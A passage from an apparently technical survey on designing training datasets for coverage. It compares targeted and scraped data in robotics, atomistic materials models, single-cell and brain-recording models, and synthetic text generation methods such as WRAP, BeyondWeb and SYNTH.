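Undirected data collection, in which demonstrations cluster around typical conditions, became less effective with each group of factors added to the test. The team fitted a power law to the failure rate of robots trained on such data. When only the objects varied, the exponent was −0.291, so halving the failure rate would take about 11 times as much data. When position and environment varied too, the exponent was −0.101, and halving the failure rate would take about 950 times as much. With 32,000 of these demonstrations, the robot picked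 and placed objects successfully 40 per cent of the time in the full test. Targeted collection reached roughly 85 to 95 per cent with 6,000 to 8,000 demonstrations.

That comparison somewhat overstates the targeted method's advantage, because the team used results on the same grid of factors to decide what to collect. The clustered data was also a weak baseline. Demonstrations spread more evenly, without attention to which combinations were failing, needed only about two to four times as many examples as the targeted ones. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, report an even larger contrast for a real robot in new surroundings, with 77.5 per cent success after planned variation and 2.5 per cent for a baseline that made no attempt to vary the surroundings.

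### Measuring diversity without a list

It would be convenient to measure a dataset's variety without naming any factors. Lee, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Scale*, do this with a diversity coefficient. They take a batch of text, fine-tune the last layer of GPT-2 on it, and record how sensitive the model's predictions are to each parameter. This gives a vector that characterises the batch. The coefficient is the average distance between the vectors of two random batches:

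div(D) = E[d(f₁, f₂)]

where f₁ and f₂ are the vectors, and d is one minus the cosine of the angle between them.

A curator who simply maximised the coefficient would end up collecting gibberish, because tokens drawn uniformly at random score 0.404, well above any real corpus. Lee and colleagues use this score as their upper reference point. The lower scores look sensible, with text consisting almost entirely of one repeated token at 0.053, abstracts from the medical database PubMed at 0.168, C4 at 0.237 and The Pile at 0.246.

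The Vendi score, another common measure, estimates how many distinct kinds of item a dataset effectively contains. It starts from a table of similarities between all n items, divides the table by n, finds its eigenvalues λ_i, and computes

V = exp(−Σ_i λ_i ln λ_i)

If we treat pictures in the same cell of the shape-and-colour grid as identical and those in different cells as entirely different, the million scraped pictures in the first section have a diversity score of about 9.3, and the 3,200 designed pictures score 32. The score therefore reflects the excess of red hearts as well as the missing combinations. But any 16 equally common combinations score 16, even if none of them includes a heart. Diversity scores can help compare two versions of a corpus, but they don't identify which cases to add.

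### Balancing concepts in image-caption data

For web images, the factors can be a long list of things that appear in pictures. An early example is MetaCLIP, which Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues describe and rebuild as a baseline in *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining*. Its makers gathered 500,000 words and phrases from a dictionary database and Wikipedia article titles, searched captions for each one, and kept at most 20,000 matches for each. This reduces the share of common subjects without discarding rare ones.

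Ghosh and colleagues balance the pictures during training instead. They labelled 128 million image-caption pairs with 12,253 concepts, using one model to suggest what was in each picture and another to locate it. At every step they draw 20,480 pairs at random and train on 4,096 of them, chosen one at a time. A picture's score is the average, over its concepts, of

(t − n)/t + 1/F

where t is the target number of pictures for a concept, n is the number already chosen, and F is the number in the larger draw. A concept that has reached its target adds nothing. Suppose the target is 40 for both ducks and lakes, and the draw has 50 ducks and 200 lakes. After the program has chosen 10 ducks and 20 lakes, a picture of a duck on a lake scores about 0.64, mostly because ducks are scarce.

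A CLIP model trained this way scored 21.9 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 17.3 for random sampling and 18.2 for MetaCLIP-style selection. On Udandarao and colleagues' test of 290 rare concepts, the score rose from 5.1 to 7.5, which is a large relative gain, but the model still recognised rare concepts poorly.

Balanced coverage was not best for every purpose. Matching pictures to full captions requires a model to deal with several objects at once, so for that task the researchers chose the pictures with the most concepts. This raised the average score on two retrieval tests from 12.9 to 16.4. As with mixture weights, people have to decide what the model is for before they can judge whether a selection is balanced.

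These models were small and trained briefly by current standards, but most of the advantage remained in a longer run with ten times as many examples. The method also balances concepts one at a time, so it could represent ducks and neon signs equally without including any neon ducks.

### The factor nobody listed

As discussed in the first section, none of these methods covers a factor the designer didn't list. If the designer leaves out lighting and records every robot demonstration under the same lamp, testing on held-out combinations won't reveal the mistake, because those were recorded under that lamp too.

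A designer can add many factors without adding many cases, because the size of a covering array grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of factors. Colbourn describes a way to join two arrays that adds their row counts and multiplies their factor counts. Two of the 31-row arrays for ten factors therefore give 62 rows that cover every pair of values for 100 factors. This lets a designer include the lamp, the camera height and the colour of the tablecloth on the mere suspicion that they matter. But somebody still has to think of each factor and be able to set it separately. Each pair of values also appears only about four times on average in those 62 rows, so a model would need many examples of every row.

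Designers can also let the unlisted factors vary. Xiao and colleagues changed the table surface at random instead of giving it its own place in the grid. This keeps a surface from becoming associated with one object, but it covers only the surfaces in the building. Broad data gathered earlier can supply more of this variety. Gao and colleagues found that using existing robot datasets was critical for combining factors on a real robot, and the Berkeley robot processed its camera images with DINOv2, which had already learned from a large image collection. Both models therefore learned from more than the designed data.

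The harness experiment offers some evidence that designed variety helps outside the designed space. On ClawGym-Bench, training on the orthogonal 18 harnesses instead of one added 15 points on new combinations and 6 on Claude Code. On PinchBench, it added between 10 and 11 points on both. However, Claude Code also has prompts, tools and a way of managing context, so it mostly tests new values of factors that Bai and colleagues had listed. A stricter check is to test on ordinary data that nobody arranged into a grid. Whatever the failures have in common can then be added as a factor.

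Text poses a further problem because its factors do not vary independently. A grid of period, form and topic would include a cell for seventeenth-century letters about graphics cards, which no archive contains. The designer has to leave that cell empty or have a person or a model write the letters.

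## Scientific datasets built for coverage

Materials scientists can fill gaps in their data that collectors of historical texts cannot. If a dataset needs a crystal that nobody has made, a computer can calculate its energy and the forces on its atoms. The periodic table also provides a list of elements to cover. Models of atoms are therefore a good place to compare designed datasets with ones that researchers assembled for other purposes.

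### Forces between atoms

An interatomic potential is a function that gives the energy V of an arrangement of atoms from their elements and positions. The force on atom j is the slope of that energy with its sign reversed:

f_j = −∂V/∂r_j

where r_j is the atom's position. A simulation calculates the forces, moves every atom a tiny distance and repeats this many thousands of times. The usual way to calculate the energy is density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics that is too slow for long simulations. Researchers therefore train neural networks on DFT results and run the simulation with the network.

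Many of those results come from databases made for discovering materials. People searching for new materials look mostly for stable structures, whose atoms sit at or near an energy minimum. Mazitov, Chorna and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Atomic Diversity*, point out that simulations also reach arrangements with much higher energies. Suppose an atom displaced by x has energy ½kx², so the force on it is −kx. At x = 0 the force is zero whatever k is, so a network trained only on examples there could not learn k, the material's stiffness. An example with the atom well away from x = 0 would determine k, but the network would still need other examples to learn what happens when two atoms nearly touch.

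*Dyna-Mat* (Gawkowski, Artrith and colleagues, 2026) lists errors that earlier studies found in these models. Many models underestimated energy barriers and predicted vibrations as if crystals were softer than they are. They also did badly on surfaces and on materials under pressure.

Another problem with discovery databases is that their DFT settings can vary between compounds. Researchers have to pick a functional (the formula that approximates how electrons interact), numerical tolerances and sometimes a special correction for metal oxides. Choosing the best settings for each compound makes sense in a database used for reference, but it can give two similar structures different energies only because their settings differ. A network trained on both then has to fit a jump that does not exist in nature. *PET-MAD as a lightweight universal interatomic potential for advanced materials modeling*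 (Mazitov, Bigi and colleagues, 2025) scored one model against energies calculated with its own settings and against energies calculated with a benchmark's different settings. The model's error was three times as large against the benchmark's energies, entirely because of the mismatch in settings.

### Building the MAD dataset

Massive Atomic Diversity (MAD) contains 95,595 atomic structures covering 85 elements. About half of the structures come from existing collections, and the other half were made by altering crystal structures.

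| Part of MAD | How the researchers obtained it | Structures |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk crystals | From an existing database | 33,596 |
| Rattled crystals | Moved each atom at random, typically by about a fifth of its radius in each direction | 30,044 |
| Randomised crystals | Put random elements in the atoms' places and adjusted the volume | 2,800 |
| Surfaces | Cleaved a crystal along a random plane | 5,589 |
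| Clusters | Cut out two to eight neighbouring atoms | 9,071 |
| Two-dimensional crystals | From an existing database | 2,676 |
| Molecular crystals | From an existing collection | 8,578 |
| Molecular fragments | From an existing collection | 3,241 |

Many of the damaged structures are too unstable to last. Training on them exposes a model to the large forces that stable crystals lack, so that it does not fail when a simulation reaches an unusual arrangement of atoms. The team recalculated every structure, including those taken from elsewhere, with the same DFT settings.

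MAD is a designed dataset in the sense used here because its developers chose which kinds of variation to include (element, distortion, surface, size). They sampled each kind mostly at random rather than filling in a grid.

### Results against larger datasets

Mazitov, Bigi and colleagues trained a small network called PET-MAD on the dataset and compared it with four widely used models. They describe the competing datasets as 100 to 1,000 times larger than MAD, but for these four models the figure is about 17 to 340 times. They scored each model against test structures recalculated with the settings used for its training data. The table gives the average energy error in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom.

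| Model | Structures in dataset | MPtrj (crystals) | Alexandria (crystals) | Matbench (crystals) | OC2020 (molecules on surfaces) | SPICE (molecules) | MD22 (large molecules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET-MAD | 95,595 | 22.3 | 49.0 | 31.3 | 18.3 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MACE-MP-0 | 1.58 million | 15.1 | 65.4 | 58.5 | 82.4 | 10.6 | 9.4 |
| SevenNet | 1.58 million | 9.8 | 47.6 | 47.5 | 45.7 | 11.3 | 11.1 |
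| MatterSim | 17 million | 21.3 | 21.2 | 38.2 | 31.5 | 21.3 | 28.6 |
| Orb-v2 | 32.1 million | 5.6 | 13.2 | 37.9 | 19.8 | 59.0 | 174.3 |

PET-MAD came last on MPtrj and fourth on Alexandria, two large crystal databases. Orb-v2, which had trained on both, was far ahead. On molecules the order reversed, and Orb-v2's error on MD22 was about 90 times PET-MAD's. MAD, the dataset PET-MAD trained on, has fewer than 12,000 molecular structures, but they helped more with predicting molecules than tens of millions of crystals did.

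The comparison does not isolate the effect of the data, because the networks also differ in size and design. Some test sets were small too, with only 89 structures for OC2020.

Mazitov and colleagues also used six kinds of simulation to compare PET-MAD with networks each trained for a single material. PET-MAD put the melting point of gallium arsenide at 1,111 kelvin, with an uncertainty of 72, and the specialised network put it at 1,169. For barium titanate, a crystal that changes structure as it warms, the two models' transition temperatures agreed to within 30 degrees, although PET-MAD's energy error was about 55 times as large as the specialised network's. The general model was evidently accurate enough to estimate these temperatures.

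### What consistency costs

Gallium arsenide melts at 1,511 kelvin. Both networks predicted a melting point hundreds of degrees too low because they had learned from inaccurate DFT calculations, and more examples from the same calculations would not have helped.

Some errors of this kind were accepted deliberately in MAD. Its calculations leave out magnetism and dispersion (a weak attraction that helps hold molecular materials together), and they treat strongly interacting electrons poorly. These effects could not be included consistently for all 85 elements, so MAD omits them everywhere. A model trained on MAD is therefore a poor choice for strongly magnetic materials. In simulations at room temperature, PET-MAD's water was too ordered and its heat capacity was closer to that of ice, a known fault of this type of functional.

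In *High-quality, high-information datasets for universal atomistic machine learning*, Malosso, Bigi and colleagues (2026) reduced some of these errors with a larger version, MAD-1.6. It has 362,646 structures covering 102 elements, all calculated with a more accurate functional, though still without magnetism. The new parts are closer to the systematic designs of the previous section. The team placed every pair of elements at ten distances, from nearly overlapping to just touching, and aimed to include every combination of three elements at least once.

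Allowing repeats, 102 elements give 182,104 combinations of three, but the three-atom part of the finished dataset has only 92,278 structures. DFT calculations don't always converge, and Malosso and colleagues discarded structures with extreme forces. They then trained a preliminary model that estimates its own uncertainty, and removed any structure for which the model's error was more than three times that estimate. This last filter removed about 12 per cent of the remaining three-atom structures but almost none of the ordinary crystals. An error that far above the estimate may mean that the DFT result is faulty, or that the structure behaves in a way the model has not learned. They published the rejected structures so that others can check them.

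Another, deliberately absurd test simulated particles containing one atom of each of the 102 elements, at temperatures up to 3,000 kelvin. The simulations stayed stable, and at low temperatures the particles expelled all the noble gases and nothing else, as a chemist would expect.

### Choosing the same number of structures in two ways

A cleaner comparison keeps the number of structures fixed and changes only how researchers choose them. Chorna, Malosso and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical universal open structure dataset for atomistic modeling*, did this with almost 1.7 billion structures from more than 1,000 public sources. They used a network to turn each structure into a vector, then applied farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the structure farthest from everything already chosen:

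next = argmax_x min_j d(x, s_j)

where d is the distance between two vectors and the s_j are the structures chosen so far. If four structures lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 10, and the first choice is 0, the method picks 10 next, then 2, then 1. A random choice of two would often miss the one at 10.

The collection was very lopsided. When the researchers assigned every structure to the nearest of 16.8 million chosen ones, just 117 of those accounted for half of the collection. Nearly a billion small organic molecules from a single source occupied a tiny region. Molecules made up more than half of the collection but only about 3.5 per cent of the chosen structures.

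Chorna and colleagues then recalculated up to 20,000 structures chosen at random and up to 20,000 chosen by farthest-point selection, all with the same DFT settings, and trained the same kind of network on each set. Random selection was competitive on average error, but farthest-point selection was up to ten times better on measures that emphasise the worst cases. The network trained on the random set was accurate for common structures but had enormous errors on rare ones, while the network trained on the farthest-point set was about equally accurate across all structures. Each network did better on test structures chosen in the same way as its training set.

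Random selection had the advantage of larger structures, which supplied about six times as many forces to learn from. Even so, the experiment gives no general reason to prefer coverage for someone who only simulates common organic molecules. Coverage matters for a potential that people will use on any kind of structure, because one badly wrong force can ruin a simulation. The measure of distance also came from a trained network, so a different network might have led to a different selection.

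### What the largest datasets add

The same research group has also produced some of the best evidence for very large datasets. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained a network on OMat24, a much larger set of inorganic materials, and then fine-tuned it on MAD. Its test error was 50 per cent lower than that of a network trained on MAD alone. Malosso and colleagues likewise started their MAD-1.6 models from networks trained on OMat24. Chorna and colleagues trained models on their 20,000 diverse structures and found that starting from such a network, instead of from scratch, cut the average force error from 583 to 191 meV per ångström.

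Models trained on large datasets also lead Matbench Discovery, a public leaderboard for predicting which materials are stable. In June 2026, Bigi and colleagues reported that their 730-million-parameter network, trained on OMat24 and two other large datasets, scored 0.924 out of 1, just below the best open model's 0.925. The leaderboard mainly tests the task that discovery databases were built for, and its reference energies use the same settings as two of those databases.

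Gawkowski and colleagues tested 15 models on 17 DFT simulations of materials at realistic temperatures. The median force error was 0.166 electronvolts per ångström for models trained on MPtrj alone and 0.106 for those trained on MPtrj and Alexandria. It fell to 0.063 for models that had mostly trained on OMat24 as well, and to 0.054 for those trained on several datasets of materials and molecules.

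This result may not be due to scale alone, because the larger datasets were also more varied. OMat24 includes structures in motion, similar to those in the test, while earlier datasets had mostly relaxed ones. Gawkowski and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of scale and variety from their results. Errors in predicted pressure did not fall steadily with more data. The researchers suspect that the DFT tolerances used for the large datasets were tight enough for energies and forces but too loose for pressure.

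A very large dataset can still fail to cover a whole class of matter. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the internal vectors of 59 scientific models. On materials from OMat24, which most of the atomic models had trained on, the better models produced similar and detailed vectors. On molecules from OMol25, a large molecular dataset, nearly all the models produced vectors with little information. Chorna and colleagues warn that, conversely, models trained on OMol25 may be unreliable for solid materials. For atomic models, the best approach at present seems to be training on a large, varied dataset, then on a smaller one with consistent measurements and deliberate coverage.

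### Cells: when more data stops helping

Biologists can't calculate what an unobserved cell would do, so they depend on measurements. Single-cell studies record how active each gene is in individual cells, and the largest collections now contain over 100 million cells. *Evaluating the role of pretraining dataset size and diversity* (2026) trained 400 models on data from a corpus of 22.2 million cells and ran 6,400 experiments with them. Performance tended to level off at a fraction of the size of current training sets, and there was no clear scaling law like those found for language models.

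*Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* reports a more optimistic result. The performance of Geneformer, a model trained on about 104 million cells, improved as a power law in the number of parameters. The two findings are compatible, since making a model larger is different from training it on more cells. Pretraining loss can also keep falling after a model has stopped improving at the tasks biologists care about.

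The choice of cells can still matter despite the early plateau. In *Consequences of training data composition for deep learning models in single-cell biology*, Nadig, Thoutam and colleagues varied the kinds of cell in the training data, using human blood formation as their example. Models generalised poorly to cell types missing from training. Adding cancerous cells to a corpus of healthy ones did not necessarily help with new cancerous cells, but adding cells from developing embryonic stem cells improved results on unfamiliar tasks. Perhaps developing cells pass through many intermediate states that mature ones lack, whereas one patient's cancer may reveal little about another's. A corpus designer might not have predicted these results from the cell labels.

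### Brain recordings: five sessions against 84

Recordings of brain activity vary between animals, electrodes and days. *Not All Sessions Are Equal* trained models to predict neural activity and ranked recording sessions by how useful each was alone. Models pretrained on as few as five selected sessions did better than models pretrained on all 84.

This is a striking result for data selection, but the researchers had to measure performance on the task they cared about before they could rank the sessions. This resembles choosing web pages to match a benchmark, and the best five sessions for one task might be poor for another.

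Several studies have found that more recordings do help:

- In *A Scalable, Causal, and Energy Efficient Framework for Neural Decoding* (2025), adding sessions consistently improved predictions, including for a monkey that was not in the pretraining data.
- *DIVER-1* (2025) reports that enough pretraining data could make up for differences between patients' ages and countries in recordings from inside the human skull.
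- In *iBrain* (2026), increasing the data from 500 to 7,160 hours raised the share of variation explained from 0.882 to 0.914 on one test and from 0.887 to 0.903 on another. Most of that gain came in the first 2,000 hours, and the developers suggest adding subjects and tasks as well as hours.

The training method also affects whether extra sessions help. In *Towards a “universal translator” for neural dynamics at single-cell, single-spike resolution*, models trained with one way of hiding parts of the data improved little beyond ten sessions on most measures, while models trained with another kept improving up to 34 sessions. When extra sessions stop helping, the cause may therefore be the training method rather than the data.

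### Can scale average out the differences between laboratories?

Neuroscientists disagree about how to respond to this variability. The Transmitter's *Accepting "the bitter lesson" and embracing the brain's complexity* supports training large models on vast amounts of varied data. It argues that nobody can control every relevant variable in an experiment, so findings from narrow, tightly controlled settings are unlikely to generalise. The argument for scraped text is much the same, because its unplanned variety covers factors that no designer listed.

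The Transmitter's *AI can’t solve the brain without data that fit together* makes the opposing case. Its author, who founded a data-standards company, accepts that models can sometimes separate biology from differences in method, but only when each laboratory has recorded how it made its measurements, the data overlap across laboratories, and biological differences don't coincide with differences in method.

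One of the essay's examples is a small voltage that arises where two liquids meet in the recording equipment. If a laboratory does not correct for it, its readings are off by 10 to 15 millivolts, and laboratories often publish data without saying whether they made the correction. Suppose neurons of type 1 really rest at −70 millivolts and those of type 2 at −64. Laboratory A records only type 1 and does not make the correction, so its readings are 12 millivolts too high. Laboratory B records only type 2 and corrects properly. The pooled data then show −58 for type 1 and −64 for type 2, which reverses their order. A million more recordings from each laboratory would make both averages more precise but would not correct the order.

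If laboratory A also records a few type 2 neurons, it gets −52 millivolts where laboratory B gets −64. The difference is the 12-millivolt offset, which can then be subtracted from the type 1 readings. The same condition applied to the earlier example of coloured shapes, where the training examples had to connect every colour and shape.

Scale can also help when many laboratories record each type of neuron. If their offsets vary independently with a standard deviation of s, the average over m laboratories has an error of about s/√m. With an s of 6 millivolts, 36 laboratories would reduce the error to about 1 millivolt. More recordings from the same laboratories would not reduce it further, and the calculation fails if the laboratories that study type 1 tend to share a habit that shifts their measurements in the same direction.

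There is some evidence that missing records matter in practice. The essay describes work by Shreejoy Tripathy and colleagues, who reconstructed the experimental conditions behind thousands of published measurements. After they allowed for those conditions, the accuracy of matching new recordings to known types of neuron rose from 48 to 81 per cent. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* describes a model pretrained on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and humans. The model was useful on eight tasks, but its developers thought further scaling was unlikely to overcome the variability of the sensors. Gene data show a similar problem. In *Self-supervised representation learning on gene expression data*, only one of three pretraining methods helped when the pretraining and later data came from different sources, even though the researchers had processed both in the same way.

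### What carries over to language

Text has no agreed list of factors comparable to the periodic table, and no equivalent of DFT, which can compute an answer for nearly any arrangement of atoms a designer invents. Arithmetic and code are partial exceptions, because a program can check a sum or run the code. For most writing, such as letters or jokes, nobody can calculate whether a new example is right.

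Language may also need less selection than brain recordings. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that models keep improving with scale only if their data contain an almost continuous supply of rarer and harder things to learn. Web text seems to provide this through its many obscure facts and specialised subjects, while another hour of recordings from the same animal doing the same task probably adds little. Large models can also handle mixed sources better than small ones. In *AOT-POT* (2026), which covers simulations of physical systems such as fluids, adding more kinds of simulation slightly lowered the average error of a medium-sized standard network, but smaller networks did not benefit reliably.

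Chorna and colleagues' testing method would transfer to language quite easily. Most comparisons of text corpora report average scores. Random selection also did well on average scores for atoms, but an average can hide very large errors on rare cases. A corpus builder could train one model on text chosen for coverage and another on the same amount of text chosen at random, then report the worst results alongside the average.

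The neuroscientists' conditions apply more loosely to text. If all the medical text in a corpus came through an extractor that deletes tables and all the financial text through one that keeps them, a model could learn that medical writing has no tables, and more pages from the same two pipelines would not correct it. Running some pages from each subject through both extractors would break the link between subject and extractor. Recording each document's source may also help, as a simple label did when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with junk.

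## Using generated text to fill gaps

If a text corpus lacks a certain kind of letter or recipe, a language model can write examples, on almost any subject and in almost any style. Whether they add anything to the corpus depends largely on where their information comes from.

| Method | Source of the facts | What the designer chooses | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | An existing document | The documents and the new form | WRAP, Nemotron-CC, BeyondWeb |
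| Textbook writing | Mostly the generating model's parameters | The topics and the intended readers | phi, Cosmopedia |
| Seeded generation | Chosen passages, called seeds | The seeds and a list of constraints on what to write about them | SYNTH |

The boundaries are loose, since a model that rewrites a page can slip in something it learned elsewhere.

### Rewriting a page

Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training, or WRAP, made rephrasing popular in 2024. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) used much the same method in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They rephrased pages from Common Crawl using a model with seven billion parameters, with one prompt for a full article in the style of Wikipedia and another for questions and answers that covered everything on the page. The outputs averaged about 550 tokens. The researchers discarded the extremely short and long ones and mixed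 the rest with ordinary web text.

One of their sample pages advertises a cooling unit for a Porsche 911. The Wikipedia-style version turns the sales copy into three tidy paragraphs and keeps most of the facts. The question-and-answer version is worse. The advertisement says the part "bolts in stock location", meaning that it attaches where the original part did, but the rewrite includes a question about where the bolts will be installed. It also describes the standard unit as having 100 per cent more cooling area than the standard unit. Nobody can check billions of pages for mistakes like these.

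Nemotron-CC used five prompts to produce varied questions and answers, a condensed version, a textbook-like passage, a list of facts and a Wikipedia-style paraphrase. BeyondWeb, a commercial method, also rewrites selected pages in several forms.

Rewriting loses information as well as garbling it. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *RePro*, listed the key points in 30,000 web pages and checked which survived rewriting. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small rephraser, rewarding it for raising a page's quality score and for staying close to the original in meaning, layout and length. The rephraser preserved 95 per cent of the key points and cut omissions by up to 92 per cent compared with models given only a prompt, including one with 70 billion parameters.

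Rephrasing fills gaps in form, such as a shortage of questions and answers, but even a perfect rephraser leaves the topics a corpus covers almost unchanged. If a crawl has no pages about rivers, the rewritten crawl will have none either.

### Writing from a topic

Generated textbooks can add subjects that a corpus lacks. Microsoft's phi models made this method well known. Cosmopedia, an open imitation, contains more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories written by the open model Mixtral. The prompts came from web pages and covered a list of topics fixed in advance.

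Kang and colleagues made their own version in two steps. They gave a model a web page and had it outline a ten-chapter textbook for schoolchildren, students, experts or the general public. They then had it write each chapter from the outline alone, often with exercises and answers. Since an outline contains few facts, most of the details in a chapter must come from what the model learned in training.

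Errors can appear as early as the outline. One sample outline, for a book about the Baltimore Orioles baseball team's spring training, calls for a description of the team's two main training fields but names the second as the Gulf Coast League, which is a league. A chapter that followed this outline would have to describe a field that does not exist.

A generator that has learned about rivers can write about them even if the new corpus has no pages on the subject. In that sense, generating textbook text fills gaps in one corpus with material from the corpus that trained the generator, so it can't supply facts the generator never learned.

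### One-third rephrased, two-thirds web

Kang and colleagues compared these methods by training more than 1,000 models, with between 100 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. For each kind of generated text, they compared training on web text alone, on generated text alone, and on mixtures with one-third or two-thirds generated text. They measured loss on Wikipedia articles and 14 kinds of English text from The Pile, leaving out code and mathematics.

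At larger data budgets, training on a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than training on web text alone. Rephrased text alone gave no speed-up. Generated textbooks alone were clearly worse than web text, especially in short runs, a pattern similar to what theories of model collapse predict. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two-thirds textbooks never did.

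In a finer search with about 400 more models, the best share of Wikipedia-style rewrites was around 30 per cent for every size tested. The best share of questions and answers fell from about 50 per cent towards 30 as models and data budgets grew. The best share of textbooks was often below 5 per cent in small runs and rose in larger ones.

Rewrites by the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 were better training data than those by the 3-billion version, but the 70-billion version brought no further improvement. Its Wikipedia-style rewrites were consistently worse than those by the 8-billion version.

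The researchers also counted words and found that the best mixtures did not cover the test vocabulary better than the others. Common Crawl had the widest range of words and the word frequencies closest to those of the tests, yet it did not produce the best model. Words that were common in a test but rare in training did raise the loss, and every training set had some, such as the Danish "hvor" and the Turkish "dön".

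This is a reason not to treat a single measure of coverage as a target, though the measure was crude. Counting words, like counting the colours in the shape-and-colour grid, does not reveal missing combinations. It also gives a page of search terms the same score as a page of prose with the same vocabulary.

### When the web text is already good

The speed-up of 5 to 10 times is relative to unfiltered Common Crawl, which few developers would train on today. Rewriting removes menus, fragments and bad grammar, but a good filter also removes some of these. Yu and Xiong used a stronger baseline, the text kept by DCLM's quality classifier. In the table, a score of 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect result across 22 tests.

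| Model size | Filtered web text only | Half WRAP-style rewrites | Half rewrites from the trained rephraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.190 | 0.195 | 0.217 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.286 | 0.283 | 0.297 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.354 | 0.340 | 0.367 |

The models trained only on web text went through it about four times, and the others went through their mixtures about twice. For the two larger models, WRAP-style rewrites helped less than two more passes over the originals. The more faithful rewrites helped more than the extra passes at every model size, but the margin is far smaller than Kang and colleagues' results might suggest.

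The form of the rewrite matters too. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared prompts by training models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half from rewrites and half from the original pages. They averaged the scores over 12 tests. The researchers, most of them at Hugging Face, used the results to build a dataset called FinePhrase.

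| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| The original pages alone | 11.8 |
| DCLM, a better web corpus | 13.8 |
| Half textbook-like passages | 11.8 |
| Half Wikipedia-style rewrites | 13.1 |
| Half step-by-step tutorials | 14.3 |
| Half varied questions and answers | 14.6 |
| Half tables, each with a question | 14.8 |
| Half mathematical word problems | 15.3 |

Most kinds of rewriting improved on the original pages, but only a few beat DCLM, a better set of web pages. Those few tend to produce text that resembles tests. With the best generator, the table format scored 18.7 points higher than DCLM on SQuAD, a reading test, and that gain alone adds about 1.6 points to the average. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the same format scored 7.7, below DCLM's 9.3. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge the need to distinguish familiarity with a benchmark's format from the general quality of the data.

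Like Kang and colleagues, they found a limit to the useful size of the generator, but theirs was lower, at about one billion parameters for most prompts. Their best share of generated text was much higher, between 60 and 80 per cent. The two studies used different source pages, prompts and measures of success, so neither study's figures can safely be applied to another corpus.

Generators that followed the prompt more reliably did not necessarily produce better training data. Given the mathematics prompt, a Qwen model produced a complete problem and solution every time. SmolLM2, a model of the same size, did so only 68 per cent of the time, yet its output was better training data. In a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 texts from Qwen opened with the same word, "Problem:", whereas SmolLM2 used 1,897 different openings. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the better results from SmolLM2's data to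 this variety. SmolLM2's own training had also included rewriting, which may have helped.

### BeyondWeb

DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports larger gains, but DatologyAI sells data curation and the post advertises its product. In the main comparison, models with eight billion parameters were trained on 180 billion tokens, 60 per cent from RedPajama, a lightly cleaned web corpus, and 40 per cent generated. Average accuracy on 14 tests was 63.7 per cent with BeyondWeb, 61.1 with generated text from Nemotron-CC and 58.6 with Cosmopedia. A model trained on RedPajama alone scored 56.6 per cent, which the BeyondWeb model reached after 23 billion tokens, 7.7 times sooner.

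The largest speed-up is over a weak baseline, as in Kang and colleagues' study. DatologyAI also started from pages it had selected from DCLM with its own methods, while its WRAP baseline used rewrites of ordinary RedPajama pages, so the comparison with WRAP doesn't separate the effect of better selection from that of better rewriting.

The company's smaller experiments, which trained one-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens, are more informative. Half of the tokens came from high-quality web pages. When the other half was ordinary web text, accuracy was 45.6 per cent. Replacing that half with plain rewrites of the high-quality pages raised accuracy to 49.2 per cent, and replacing it with BeyondWeb raised it to 50.4 per cent. By DatologyAI's figures, plain rewriting therefore achieved three-quarters of BeyondWeb's gain.

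Another experiment suggests that generating textbooks takes a lot of compute for a modest benefit. Training on web pages summarised by an eight-billion-parameter model gave 46.7 per cent, against 47.1 for Cosmopedia, which was generated by a much larger model. Training on the web pages themselves, repeated twice, gave 45.5. DatologyAI suggests that both methods help partly because they pack more information into each token.

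DatologyAI also tested whether generated text can replace missing web text. It kept half of a 20-billion-token dataset and had a model write continuations in place of the rest. Training on this mix gave an accuracy of 46.2 per cent, the same as training on the full dataset and 0.7 points higher than training on the kept half repeated. But the generator had learned from far more than 20 billion tokens, as the company points out, so it may have added knowledge from outside the dataset.

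Niklaus and colleagues tested two of the prompts in the post, one for summaries and one for continuations, and neither beat DCLM. DatologyAI treats both prompts as naive, so this result is not an independent check on its full product.

### How SYNTH builds a corpus

None of these projects began with a full list of what a language model should handle. The fullest attempt to start from such a list is SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that *It's All Training* described in September 2026. Its developers, led by the French company PleIAs, wanted a single corpus to replace pretraining and all later stages. They built it in five steps.

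1. They chose 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Most came from a list of 50,000 that Wikipedia's editors consider vital, and the other 8,698 covered law, medicine and chemistry, where early tests had revealed gaps. They also added recipes and other practical pages from Wikibooks. The 10,000 most important articles supplied all their sections as seeds, while the other vital articles supplied only their introductions.
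2. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, to produce examples of good queries, reasoning and answers. With these they fine-tuned smaller models to do the same work.
3. For each seed passage, a program drew one value at random from each of several lists, or axes. One of the smaller models wrote a query to match.
4. A search program found the most similar passage from elsewhere in the collection. Another model used both passages to write out some reasoning and an answer.
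5. The developers expanded every seed passage 100 times in this way, and added separate sets of arithmetic, editing, creative writing and multiple-choice questions.

The third step is the designed part. Prompting one large model with a rotating set of instructions had produced little variety in phrasing.

| Axis | Values |
|---|---|
| Type of query | Finding information, solving a problem, analysing, comparing, predicting, integrating |
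| Complexity | Simple, moderate, complex |
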